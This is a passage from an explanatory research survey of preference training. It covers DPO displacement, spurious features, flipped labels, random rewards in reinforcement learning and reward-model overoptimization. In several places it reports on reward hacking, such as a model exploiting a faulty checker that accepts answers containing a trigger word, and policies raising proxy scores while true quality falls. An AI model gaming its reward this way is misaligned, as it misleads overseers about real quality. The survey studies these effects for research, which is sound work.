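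The cause is how a language model scores tokens. The model turns the prompt into a vector (a list of numbers) and has another vector for each token. To score a token, it multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. A DPO update that favors "No" over "Never" moves the prompt's vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector, so whatever the two vectors have in common cancels out.

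An invented example with two-number vectors shows how this can favour "Yes". The first number stands for agreement and the second for how ordinary the word is as an answer. Let "Yes" be (1, 1), "No" be (−1, 1) and "Never" be (−1.5, −1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0.5, 2). Moving in this direction increases agreement because "Never" is a stronger denial than "No". Moving by (0.5, 2) raises the score of "No" by 1.5 and that of "Yes" by 2.5, and lowers the score of "Never" by 2.75.

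| Movement | "No" | "Yes" | "Never" | Margin (beta = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 85% | 10% | 5% | 0 |
| 1 unit | 76% | 24% | 0.06% | 0.43 |
| 4 units | 13% | 87% | almost 0% | 1.7 |

The pair counts as correct from the first step, and its margin keeps growing, while the model goes from mostly answering "No" to mostly answering "Yes". In the previous section, a response that the training pairs almost never covered could become the model's main response while accuracy stayed high. Razin and colleagues found that gradient descent had a similar effect in real networks, even though the label was correct.

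For longer responses, the analysis predicts more displacement when the model represents the chosen and rejected responses similarly. The researchers tested this by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusing unsafe requests. The model refused 74.4% of the unsafe requests in a benchmark before this training and 33.4% afterwards. Removing the pairs with the most similar responses prevented the drop, and worked better than adding a fine-tuning term to the loss.

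Later work supports the finding that displacement is common. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to drive both probabilities towards zero, and looks for losses that avoid it. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still calls displacement a critical issue and links it to pairs of similar responses. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* suggests that displacement also occurs because updates from one pair spill over onto similar responses in other pairs. The one-prompt experiment shows that displacement can occur without spillover, though spillover may worsen it in a full dataset.

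The two Qwen datasets that harmed the Tülu model fit this pattern, because the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was learning to avoid responses better than its own. But displacement can be harmless, so counting cases of it doesn't measure how often it is catastrophic.

### A model with five possible outputs

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses only five possible outputs, so the whole course of training can be calculated exactly. Wahi gave each output a starting probability, a true reward and a proxy score, then calculated what happens as optimization for the proxy gets stronger. One of his methods multiplies each starting probability by exp(λ × proxy score) and rescales the results to sum to 1. This is the ideal model from the first section, with λ equal to 1/beta, so a larger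 λ means a weaker KL penalty.

The first proxy scores the common outputs roughly correctly but badly overrates two rare ones, d and e. The table shows the distribution at the start, near the peak of true reward (λ = 6), and at the end of Wahi's range (λ = 20).

| Output | True reward | Proxy score | Probability at start | At λ = 6 | At λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 50% | 1% | almost 0% |
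| b | 0.50 | 0.45 | 30% | 13% | almost 0% |
| c | 0.90 | 0.80 | 16% | 55% | 20% |
| d | 0.40 | 0.92 | 3.5% | 25% | 47% |
| e | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.5% | 6% | 33% |
| **Average true reward** | | | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| **Average proxy score** | | | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

The proxy score rises throughout. At first, probability moves from the worthless output a to b and c, and true reward more than doubles. Once a has almost disappeared, most of the remaining gains in proxy score come from replacing c with d and e, and true reward falls.

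Preference accuracy would not help find the peak in true reward. If the proxy labels the pairs, the implicit reward of each output is its proxy score plus a constant, so the model orders every pair as labelled at any λ above zero. Accuracy is therefore 100% when true reward has barely moved from 0.31, at the peak, and at the end.

Checking the labels against true quality wouldn't have given much warning either. This proxy correctly orders 94% of pairs of different outputs drawn from the starting model. Its mistakes all involve d or e, which the starting model rarely produces.

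The second proxy overrates output a, the most common output, and orders only 21% of such pairs correctly. With this proxy, true reward falls from the beginning and reaches about 0.09 at λ = 20. Whether true reward rises and then falls therefore depends on where the proxy's errors lie. Wahi chose the numbers to illustrate this and trained no language models, so the position of the peak can't be used to decide when a real training run should stop.

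### Correct labels that teach irrelevant features

Wahi's proxies give some pairs the wrong label, but a model can learn the wrong thing even when every label is right. If the better response also tends to be longer or to contain more emojis, a model can also lower its loss by favouring length or emojis. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) explains that more data of the same kind doesn't fix this, because the correlation is a property of the data source rather than an accident of a small sample.

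In one toy experiment, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct recommends one of two hotels. A hotel's value depends on its price, distance and star rating, plus a fixed random term. Seven other details, such as the age of the building, don't affect the hotel's value but are correlated with it in the training data. This correlation is reversed in the test data.

In an earlier experiment with a similar hotel task, a model trained with DPO on correct labels picked the better hotel in 92% of new pairs drawn from the same source as the training data. Its accuracy was 74% when the irrelevant details no longer correlated with value, and 64% when the correlation was reversed. A developer who tested the model only on held-out pairs from the original source would have missed these drops.

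One remedy is to add ties, meaning pairs of equally good responses that differ in their irrelevant features, and to choose the "winner" of each at random. If the model has a margin of m on a tie, its expected loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log \sigma(m) + \log \sigma(-m)\right]$$

The average loss on a tied pair with a random label is lowest, at 0.693, when the margin is zero. A margin of 2 gives a loss of 0.127 when the label agrees with the model and 2.127 when it doesn't, which averages 1.127. Since the two responses are equally good, the model can shrink the margin only by relying less on the irrelevant features. In the earlier hotel experiment, adding ties that differed strongly in those features raised accuracy on the reversed test from 64% to 87%, while accuracy on ordinary new pairs stayed at 92% despite the improvement.

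To get this benefit from fewer ties, Moya and colleagues first trained a model on the ordinary pairs, then measured its margin on every available tie and kept the ties with the largest margins. Training on a tie has no effect if the model already has no preference, but it strongly reduces the model's reliance on the irrelevant features if the margin is large. With the 500 ties with the largest margins, accuracy on the reversed hotel test was 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for 500 ties picked at random.

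In a second task, the safer of two responses was always preferred, and the researchers inserted emojis that usually pointed to the safer response in training but to the other response in the test. Test accuracy was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones. The method still helped, but even with selected ties the model got almost a third of the pairs wrong.

A large margin is suspicious here only because the experimenters know that the responses are equally good. In the hotel task, they could guarantee this by copying the irrelevant details from another hotel. There is no such guarantee for ordinary text, and Moya and colleagues do not resolve how to build reliable ties from natural preference data.

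### How far the toy results carry over

These experiments show that certain effects can occur and, in several cases, why. They also predict the direction of an effect, and the 8B model's response to swapped labels agreed with the prediction. But they are a poor guide to its size. Preferring three headings to two multiplied the number of headings by 14, while preferring a model's own answers to a weaker model's raised its benchmark average by less than 1%. Because the experimenters choose the data, they also can't show how often an effect occurs in ordinary training.

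Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, looked for the hotel problem in ordinary preference data. If the chosen responses all come from one model and the rejected ones all come from another, any habit that differs between the two models predicts the label. For a feature that a response either has or lacks, the accuracy of predicting the label from that feature alone is

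$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

where p_c and p_r are the shares of the two models' responses that have it. If one model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the other in 30%, bullet points alone predict the label 75% of the time.

One study compared preference pairs built from two models' responses, labelled by model size as in Geng and colleagues' method, with an existing dataset in which a judge had ranked responses from many models. Preference accuracy during training was about 27% higher with the two-model pairs, but those pairs led to worse models. OLMo-2-1B gained an average of 4.8 points across four benchmarks when trained on the judged dataset, and lost 0.14 points when trained on the two-model pairs, averaged over several choices of the two models.

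Style probably isn't the whole reason for the gap in accuracy. Labels based on model size are perfectly consistent, whereas a judge makes erratic choices that no model can predict, so the two-model pairs would be easier to learn regardless of style. Curci and colleagues didn't test whether altering the responses' style would remove the damage. When they drew responses from nine models instead of two, still without a judge, the average score rose for three of the four models they trained. This supports their explanation, although the results remained well below those from the judged data.

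Their findings are also hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, who used two-model pairs to raise OLMo-2-7B's score from 50.0 to 55.0, about what it reached with its original preference data. The two groups used different models to generate the pairs and trained models of different sizes, and nobody has yet isolated which difference matters. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports another failure, in which pairs from a 7B and a 3B model lowered a stronger model's score on a question-answering benchmark by 1.3 points. Weak pairs can help, but these results don't justify assuming that they will.

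Swapping the labels doesn't always do harm. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, trained a reasoning model, Nemotron-8B, on pairs of worked solutions to mathematics problems. It scored about 71.1% before training. Training it to prefer correct solutions raised its score to 73.0%, but training it to prefer incorrect ones also raised its score. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of what the model learned concerned the quality of the reasoning, not the final answer. In the heading experiment, swapping the labels reversed the only difference the experimenters had deliberately created. Worked solutions differ in many ways, so swapping right and wrong answers may leave most of the useful differences unchanged.

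## Experiments that corrupt the labels on purpose

The crudest way to corrupt a preference dataset is to swap every label, as Geng and colleagues did with the headings. To test the effect of partial errors, researchers flip a known share of the labels in an existing dataset and train on the result.

### Random errors and learnable ones

Suppose a share e of the test labels is wrong and the errors fall at random. A model with a true accuracy of a agrees with a label if both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

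$$(1-e)\,a + e\,(1-a) \;=\; e + (1-2e)\,a$$

When 20% of the labels are wrong (e = 0.2), a perfect model scores 0.80, a model that is right 70% of the time scores 0.62, and one that guesses still scores 0.50. Noise moves scores towards 0.50 but keeps the models in the same order, as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. It also shrinks a true lead of 5 points to 3, which takes nearly three times as many test pairs to detect.

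Suppose the labels always favour the longer response, and the longer response is better in 70% of pairs. These labels are wrong 30% of the time, the same as labels with 30% random flips, but the two sets look very different in a log.

| Training and test labels | Share wrong | What an ideal learner picks up | Accuracy on these labels | Accuracy on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0% | quality | 100% | 100% |
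| 30% flipped at random | 30% | quality | 70% | 100% |
| Longer response always wins | 30% | length | 100% | 70% |

The model trained on labels that follow length perfectly is worse than the one trained with 30% of labels flipped at random, but it has higher preference accuracy. The margin also makes the worse model look better. With 30% random flips, the ideal margin is only 0.85, as it was for raters who split 70–30, while training on labels that follow length perfectly keeps increasing the margin.

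Random noise in the labels therefore limits how high accuracy on held-out pairs can go. An accuracy of 80% could mean a perfect model and noisy labels, or a weaker model and clean ones. But a bias that the model can learn may not show up in held-out accuracy at all.

The table is based on the assumptions that a model can still learn quality perfectly from noisy labels and that a model which ranks responses well also writes well. Experiments that deliberately flip labels test both.

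### Random flips hurt the writing more than the ranking

In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) trained a small Qwen model with DPO on about 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which language models scored the responses. They flipped 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the training labels at random and ran the training three times at each rate. They measured accuracy on unflipped test labels. They also measured a win rate by using a reward model to compare each trained model's responses to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained for two passes on unflipped labels.

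| Labels flipped | Accuracy, one pass | Win rate, one pass | Accuracy, two passes | Win rate, two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64.7% | 37.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| 10% | 65.5% | 33.6% | 65.5% | 45.9% |
| 20% | 65.7% | 30.1% | 64.8% | 41.7% |
| 30% | 65.9% | 26.4% | 65.3% | 34.5% |

After two passes, flipping 30% of the labels lowered accuracy by 1.4 points and the win rate by 15.5 points. After one pass, accuracy rose slightly with the flip rate, while the win rate fell by 11.4 points. Someone who had only the accuracy figures would conclude that the flips did almost no harm.

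Most developers don't have a clean test set. If 30% of the test labels had also been flipped, the noise formula implies that measured accuracy would have been 56.1% instead of 65.3%, and the developer would have seen a drop of more than 10 points. That drop would have been a useful warning, but nearly all of it would have come from errors in the test labels rather than the change in the model.

The formula for the ideal model may explain why a model that ranks responses as well as before writes worse ones. With 70% support and a beta of 0.1, it multiplies the preferred response's odds by about 4,800. Flipping 20% of the labels lowers the apparent support to 62% and the factor to about 134. The preferred response still gains, so the pair still counts as correct, but the model moves far less towards it. The size of that change affects what the model writes, but accuracy depends only on its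 direction.

Luo and colleagues also ran simulations with known true preferences, and the results fit this explanation. Randomly flipping 40% of the labels raised the error in DPO's estimate of the preferences from 0.16 to 0.87. Methods designed for noisy labels reduced the average error from 0.63 to about 0.4, but hardly changed the error in direction. The language-model results fit too. Two passes over labels with 30% flipped gave a win rate of 34.5%, close to the 37.8% from a single pass over unflipped labels, so the flips acted much like a shorter training run. This is still an inference, because the experiment didn't separate direction from size in the language model itself.

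### Flips that follow a pattern

In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) chose which labels to flip using a formula based on features of each pair of responses, such as their lengths. They trained Pythia-1B, another small model, on two datasets. They then measured its accuracy on unflipped test labels and its win rate against the same model before preference training, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

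| Labels flipped | HH_Golden accuracy | HH_Golden win rate | UltraFeedback accuracy | UltraFeedback win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | 87.0% | 68.2% | 67.0% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 34.1% | 61.8% | 60.1% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 30.0% | 58.6% | 56.4% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 21.1% | 55.4% | 64.7% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 26.9% | 51.9% | 64.4% |

On HH_Golden, flipping a tenth of the labels produced a model that ranked 93.5% of clean pairs correctly but lost about two-thirds of its comparisons with the model it started from. The opposite happened on UltraFeedback, where the model trained with 40% of labels flipped ranked pairs barely better than chance but beat its starting model 64% of the time. Win rates on UltraFeedback fall and then rise as the labels get worse, so chance variation between runs is probably large, but it can hardly explain the fall from 87% to 34% on HH_Golden.

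Xu and colleagues attribute the damage on HH_Golden to the large difference between its chosen and rejected responses, which seem to come from distinct sources. The accuracy figures suggest that the model learned the flips as a pattern. A model that had learned them completely would score about 89%, 79%, 70% and 60% on clean labels as the flip rate rose, and the actual scores are within five points of these. If the model did learn the pattern, its accuracy on held-out pairs flipped in the same way would have dropped little or not at all, as in the length example.

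The mismatch also appears in models larger than 1B. With 20% of UltraFeedback's labels flipped, Llama-3.1-8B reached 74% accuracy and a 63% win rate, while Mistral-7B reached 71% accuracy and a 46% win rate. The two models differed by less than three points in accuracy but by 17 points in win rate.

### How many labels are wrong to begin with

"Clean" in these experiments only means that nobody deliberately flipped any labels. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compared UltraFeedback's labels on 8,000 held-out pairs with an independent reward model's preferences, and the two differed on 22.9% of the pairs.

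The reward model also makes mistakes, so a 22.9% disagreement rate doesn't mean that 22.9% of the labels are wrong. If the model errs on 10% of pairs, independently of the label errors, then about 16% of the labels are wrong. If the model and the labellers share a bias, they are wrong on the same pairs, and the disagreement rate doesn't include those errors.

The model that Luo and colleagues trained on unflipped labels scored 66.7% accuracy. If 16% of the test labels are wrong at random, its true accuracy is about 75%, and if 22.9% are wrong, it is about 81%. A modest score on a dataset like this may be due as much to wrong labels as to the model.

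### Correcting the loss for noise

If the chance of a flip is known, the loss can take it into account. Let ε be the probability that the label on a pair is flipped. The model's forecast that the labelled preference is the true one is σ(m), where m is the margin. Applying the noise formula to that forecast gives the probability of seeing the label as recorded, and the corrected loss is the negative logarithm of this probability:

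$$L = -\log\big[\,\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m)\,\big]$$

The corrected loss equals the ordinary DPO loss when ε is zero. With ε at 0.2, the loss on a single pair never exceeds 1.61, however strongly the model favors the response labeled as worse. When the margin is −5, which is a strong preference against the label, ordinary DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.99 in the next update, close to the maximum. The corrected loss gives it a weight of 0.02, so the pair has almost no effect on the update.

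Xu and colleagues prove that the corrected loss on flipped data has the same minimum as the ordinary loss on clean data, provided ε is right for every pair. We can't determine ε from the data alone, because if 62% of labels favour a response, that could be 70% support with a fifth of the labels flipped, or 62% support with none flipped. Using one ε for the whole dataset also assumes that errors don't depend on the content of the pair.

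Their method drops that assumption and estimates ε for each pair from features such as length. On HH_Golden with 40% of labels flipped, it reached 98.8% accuracy and a win rate of 78.6%, compared with 58.6% and 26.9% for ordinary DPO. But the flips followed the kind of formula the method was built to fit. If every label in a dataset favours the longer response, no correction can distinguish raters' preference for length from faulty labelling using the labels alone.

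Luo and colleagues compared several remedies on their randomly flipped data. cDPO trains the model toward less than full confidence in each label, and rDPO adjusts the loss so that the effects of random flips cancel out on average. Luo and colleagues gave both methods the true flip rate. PLC-DPO, from Cho and colleagues, uses the model's own margins to treat each label as a mixture of correct, flipped and tied. RW-DPO, from Luo and colleagues, lowers the weight of labels that clearly conflict with the model's own ranking. The results with 30% flips after two passes were as follows.

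| Method | Accuracy on unflipped labels | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 66.9% | 29.9% |
| DPO | 65.3% | 34.5% |
| rDPO | 64.3% | 40.0% |
| RW-DPO | 61.2% | 55.1% |
| PLC-DPO | 61.0% | 54.0% |

Ranking the models by win rate gives the exact reverse of ranking them by accuracy, except for the last two, which are nearly tied. Choosing by accuracy, even on unflipped labels, would have picked the model with the worst writing of the five. The cDPO result fits the explanation about margin size, because aiming for less confidence shrinks the margins without changing which response the model scores higher.

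The evidence that the two best methods find the bad labels is weak. RW-DPO flagged only 30% of the flipped pairs, and half of the pairs it flagged had not been flipped. Luo and colleagues calculated that PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no flips were added, with win rates of 52.8% and 53.8%. Much of their advantage must come from something else, perhaps from larger margins on the pairs they treat as correctly labeled.

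Cho and colleagues report better detection in their own tests. When they flipped a fifth of the labels, their method put an average weight of 0.47 on "flipped" for the pairs whose labels they had flipped and 0.20 for the rest. Removing its ability to reverse labels cut its average win rate over ordinary DPO from 59.0% to 51.6%. They acknowledge that using a model's own margins to judge labels risks turning its early mistakes into evidence against correct labels. To limit this risk, they start with ordinary DPO and phase in the corrections.

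No method can identify every flipped label, because with one label per pair, a flipped label looks the same as an honest vote from a rater in the minority. Wrong labels are easy to spot only on pairs where raters strongly favor one response. Luo and colleagues show that even someone who knew the true preferences exactly, and thought a flip as likely as not, would misjudge 27% of labels on pairs with a true margin of 1 and 12% on pairs with a margin of 2.

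Preference accuracy and writing quality can also diverge when no labels are flipped on purpose. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, trained Llama models on UltraFeedback with several versions of DPO. The model with the highest test accuracy, about 8 points above the nearest baseline, did not write the best responses. Their explanation is that accuracy counts every pair equally, so a model can raise its accuracy by getting many close pairs right while learning less from the pairs where one response is much better.

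### Random and learnable errors in reinforcement learning

The same contrast between noise and bias appears in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses an automatic checker instead of preference pairs. The model writes several answers to a problem, usually in mathematics or programming. The checker marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely.

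Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of what happens when the checker makes mistakes. If it accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of right ones, at random, the learning signal shrinks by the factor

$$J = 1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-}$$

When both error rates equal e, J is 1 − 2e, the same factor by which noisy labels shrink differences in accuracy. Learning should slow as J falls and stop when J reaches zero.

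Some models can tolerate a great deal of random error. In one surveyed study, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped.

Errors that the model can learn to trigger are far worse. Another study used arithmetic tasks and a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing a certain word. When the word was "python", the model solved 0.6% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a model can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

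### Rewards with no information at all

In the most extreme case, the reward is random, so J is zero and the model should learn nothing on average. But Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 points from correct ones. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and the Qwen model's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems.

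Shao and colleagues trace the gain to the training algorithm. To keep training stable, the algorithm limits how far each update can change the probability of a token, typically to within 20% of its previous value. A token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, but one at 90% has a limit of 108%, which it can never reach. The limit therefore restrains increases in rare tokens more than in common ones, so random rewards strengthen what the model already tends to do. Qwen's maths models tend to reason by writing out code, and their answers are more often correct when they do. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, spurious rewards raised the share of answers that reason in code from about 65% to over 90%.

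*Reasoning or Memorization* (2025) offers a different explanation, that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The paper also found no meaningful gain from random rewards on newly generated ten-step calculations, which the model can't have seen. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this view by locating layers that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall.

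*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the limit on updates has too small an effect to teach the model anything, disputing that explanation, and reports gains in models outside the Qwen family. It argues that the model's strength matters because a stronger model writes fewer wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes.

Part of the gain may also come from a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several papers on reinforcement learning, including the random-reward paper, tested the untrained models with settings that understated their ability. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, later work by the random-reward team, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, with no training.

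### Testing the explanations

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested these accounts on OLMo-2-7B, an open model whose developers released copies saved throughout its original training. It used newly generated arithmetic problems, so the model can't have memorized the answers. One copy, saved just after the developers started adding more specialized data, scored 13.5% before reinforcement learning, and random rewards raised its score by an average of 26.8 points. Memorized test answers can't explain that gain, though they may still explain much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500.

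The researchers then trained this copy and a slightly earlier one, which scored 2.5%, on the same answers with the same random rewards. When trained on answers written by the earlier copy, the later copy gained an average of 4.5 points and the earlier copy gained 0.6. When trained on answers written by the later copy, the later copy gained 13.7 points and the earlier copy gained 2.9. Since both copies received the same accidentally rewarded mistakes, the number of mistakes can't explain why the later copy gained more.

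In a third experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the problems with random tokens. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem, a copy of the model that started at 20.5% on real problems reached 68.5% in its best run. When the whole prompt was random, no run got above 23%. The model had seen no valid problem in either case, so the instruction must have made the difference. They think that random rewards can bring out an ability the model already has but doesn't reliably use, if the prompt points towards it. They don't settle how this happens, and say the model may simply have learned to produce its answers more consistently.

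The results behind these averages vary widely. The average gain of 26.8 points came from four of eight runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve copies from the same stage of training, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three copies gained more than 10. An experimenter with one model and one run could have found a large benefit, no effect or serious harm.

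Random rewards do not help every Qwen run, either. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used them as a control and measured an overall gain of 0.1 points, while the runs with informative rewards pulled ahead after about 20 steps. The randomly rewarded model still solved 25 MATH-500 problems that the original had failed in all four attempts, close to the 32 such problems solved by the model trained with the answer key. But it also lost 22 problems, compared with 12 for the model trained with the answer key.

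These rewards are for mathematical answers, and the mechanism probably doesn't carry over to preference pairs. DPO learns from fixed responses and doesn't have the limit on updates that Shao and colleagues describe. As with the hotel ties, random labels don't consistently push DPO's margin away from zero. Equal pairs also left the heading model almost unchanged.

The problem of inference does carry over to preference training. A higher benchmark score after training doesn't show that the training signal was informative, because a model can improve by using abilities it already had. A preference experiment on a single model can't rule this out unless it includes a run with random labels, and the spread in Mao and colleagues' results means that one such run may not be enough.

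## Simulations with a stand-in for true quality

Researchers can measure quality exactly if they define it as the number of bold headings, but people care about human judgments of quality. Tracking those judgments through a whole training run requires more of them than most researchers can afford. A common compromise is to replace the human raters with a large reward model. Researchers define true quality as this model's score, so they can compute it for any response at any point in training.

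### How the simulation works

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced this design for language models. A "gold" reward model plays the part of the raters, and a weaker "proxy" plays the part of the reward model that a developer would train from their labels. The experiment has four steps:

1. A language model writes pairs of responses, and the experimenters label whichever one the gold model scores higher as chosen. Gao and colleagues made 100,000 such pairs, using a gold model with 6 billion parameters.
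2. They train a proxy on these labels. Their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
3. They optimize a language model to get high scores from the proxy. The gold model plays no part in this step.
4. Along the way, they score the responses with both reward models and plot the two scores against the KL divergence from the starting model.

The gold model is usually much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) treats human preferences as too complex for a finite network to capture, and explains that the difference in size imitates this.

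Gao and colleagues used two optimization methods, reinforcement learning (as in RLHF) and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes n responses to a prompt, and the one with the highest proxy score becomes the answer. A larger n means stronger optimization. The KL divergence depends only on n and equals log n − (n−1)/n, which is about 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

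One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the selected answer was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, whose gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's, so the gold model makes mistakes too. Scores on a single prompt vary irregularly with n, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

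### Where the gold reward peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let R be the gain in gold reward over the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted their results well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. In both formulas, α drives the gain and β drives the later decline.

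To find the peak of the best-of-n curve, set its slope, α − 2βd, to zero. This gives d = α/(2β) and a peak gain of α²/(4β). The gain is back to zero at twice that distance. Take α = 1 and β = 0.2 as an invented example:

| n | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 (peak) |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

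The first ten samples give 72% of the possible gain, and going far past the peak reduces the gain only slightly. Losing all of it would take about 200 billion samples per prompt.

For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gain is α − β log d − β, which is zero at d = e^(α/β − 1). The peak gain is β times that value of d. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.79 when d = 4.48, a KL divergence of 20. The gain returns to zero at a KL divergence of 148, which a long training run can reach.

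Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has weaker support. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it probably fails for very small changes to the model.

Larger proxies had a smaller β under both methods, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. Under reinforcement learning, α was almost the same for every proxy size. At d = 1, log d is zero, so the gain equals α whatever β is. A proxy with β = 0.3 would eventually allow a gain of 3.09, compared with 1.79 for the proxy with β = 0.4, but both would give the same gain at d = 1. If the formula holds that close to the start, a small experiment with a short run mostly measures α, which differs little between good and bad proxies.

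### Why the gold reward falls

Random error in the proxy isn't enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, with a variance of 4 for the gold score and 1 for the noise. If a response's proxy score is 10 points above average, its expected gold score is 8 points above average, because 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. The proxy overstates the gain, but a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score, so the curve has no peak. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the model moving towards kinds of response on which the proxy had never been trained.

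*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that the result also depends on how extreme the proxy's errors can be. If errors are independent of quality and light-tailed, meaning that huge ones are extremely rare, the ideal model's true quality can rise without limit as the KL penalty weakens. If errors are heavy-tailed, a model can get an arbitrarily high proxy score with almost no gain in quality, even with a KL divergence close to zero.

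Suppose the proxy mistakenly gives a score of 10,000 to a response that the starting model writes once in a million times. If training raises that rate to once in a thousand, the average proxy score rises by about 10 points. The KL divergence from the starting model is only 0.006, so no ordinary KL penalty would prevent the change. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found light ones, but they doubt that real errors are independent of quality.

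More preference data delays the peak, though not by much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the simulation with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Their theory gives the achievable gain as roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K passes about log M, moving further from the starting model brings no more gain and risks over-optimization. Ignoring constants, 500 times as much data raises the useful K from 6.4 to 12.6 and the peak gain by only 40%.

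The measured peaks fitted this pattern closely, even when random noise changed a third of the labels. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy almost as well, so it is less certain that the growth follows a square root than that it is slow. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted responses from a fixed pool instead of training a policy.

### Equal accuracy, opposite faults

Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same loss on held-out pairs would be equally robust to optimization, and found weak evidence for this. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) later examined closely what models learn from two equally accurate proxies.

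Wang and colleagues used models with 1 to 2 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2 families. The gold reward was the average score from two reward models, built on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. All three families supplied responses for the preference pairs, and they trained every proxy on the same pool. With 20,000 pairs each, the Qwen proxy was clearly the most accurate, at 0.866 against 0.797 for Llama. They therefore cut the Qwen proxy's training data to 3,000 pairs. The two proxies they chose for reinforcement learning both had a held-out accuracy of 0.798.

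They then trained a Qwen policy and a Llama policy against each proxy, with three runs per combination. To measure how much of the improvement was real, they defined a capture index:

$$\text{capture index} = 1 - \frac{\text{gain in gold reward}}{\text{gain in proxy reward}}$$

Both rewards are in standard deviations of the models' scores before reinforcement learning. If the proxy reward rises by 2.0 and the gold reward by 1.2, the index is 1 − 1.2/2.0 = 0.4, so 40% of the proxy's gain doesn't appear in the gold reward. An index of 0 means the gold reward rose as much as the proxy, 1 means it didn't rise at all, and anything above 1 means it fell.

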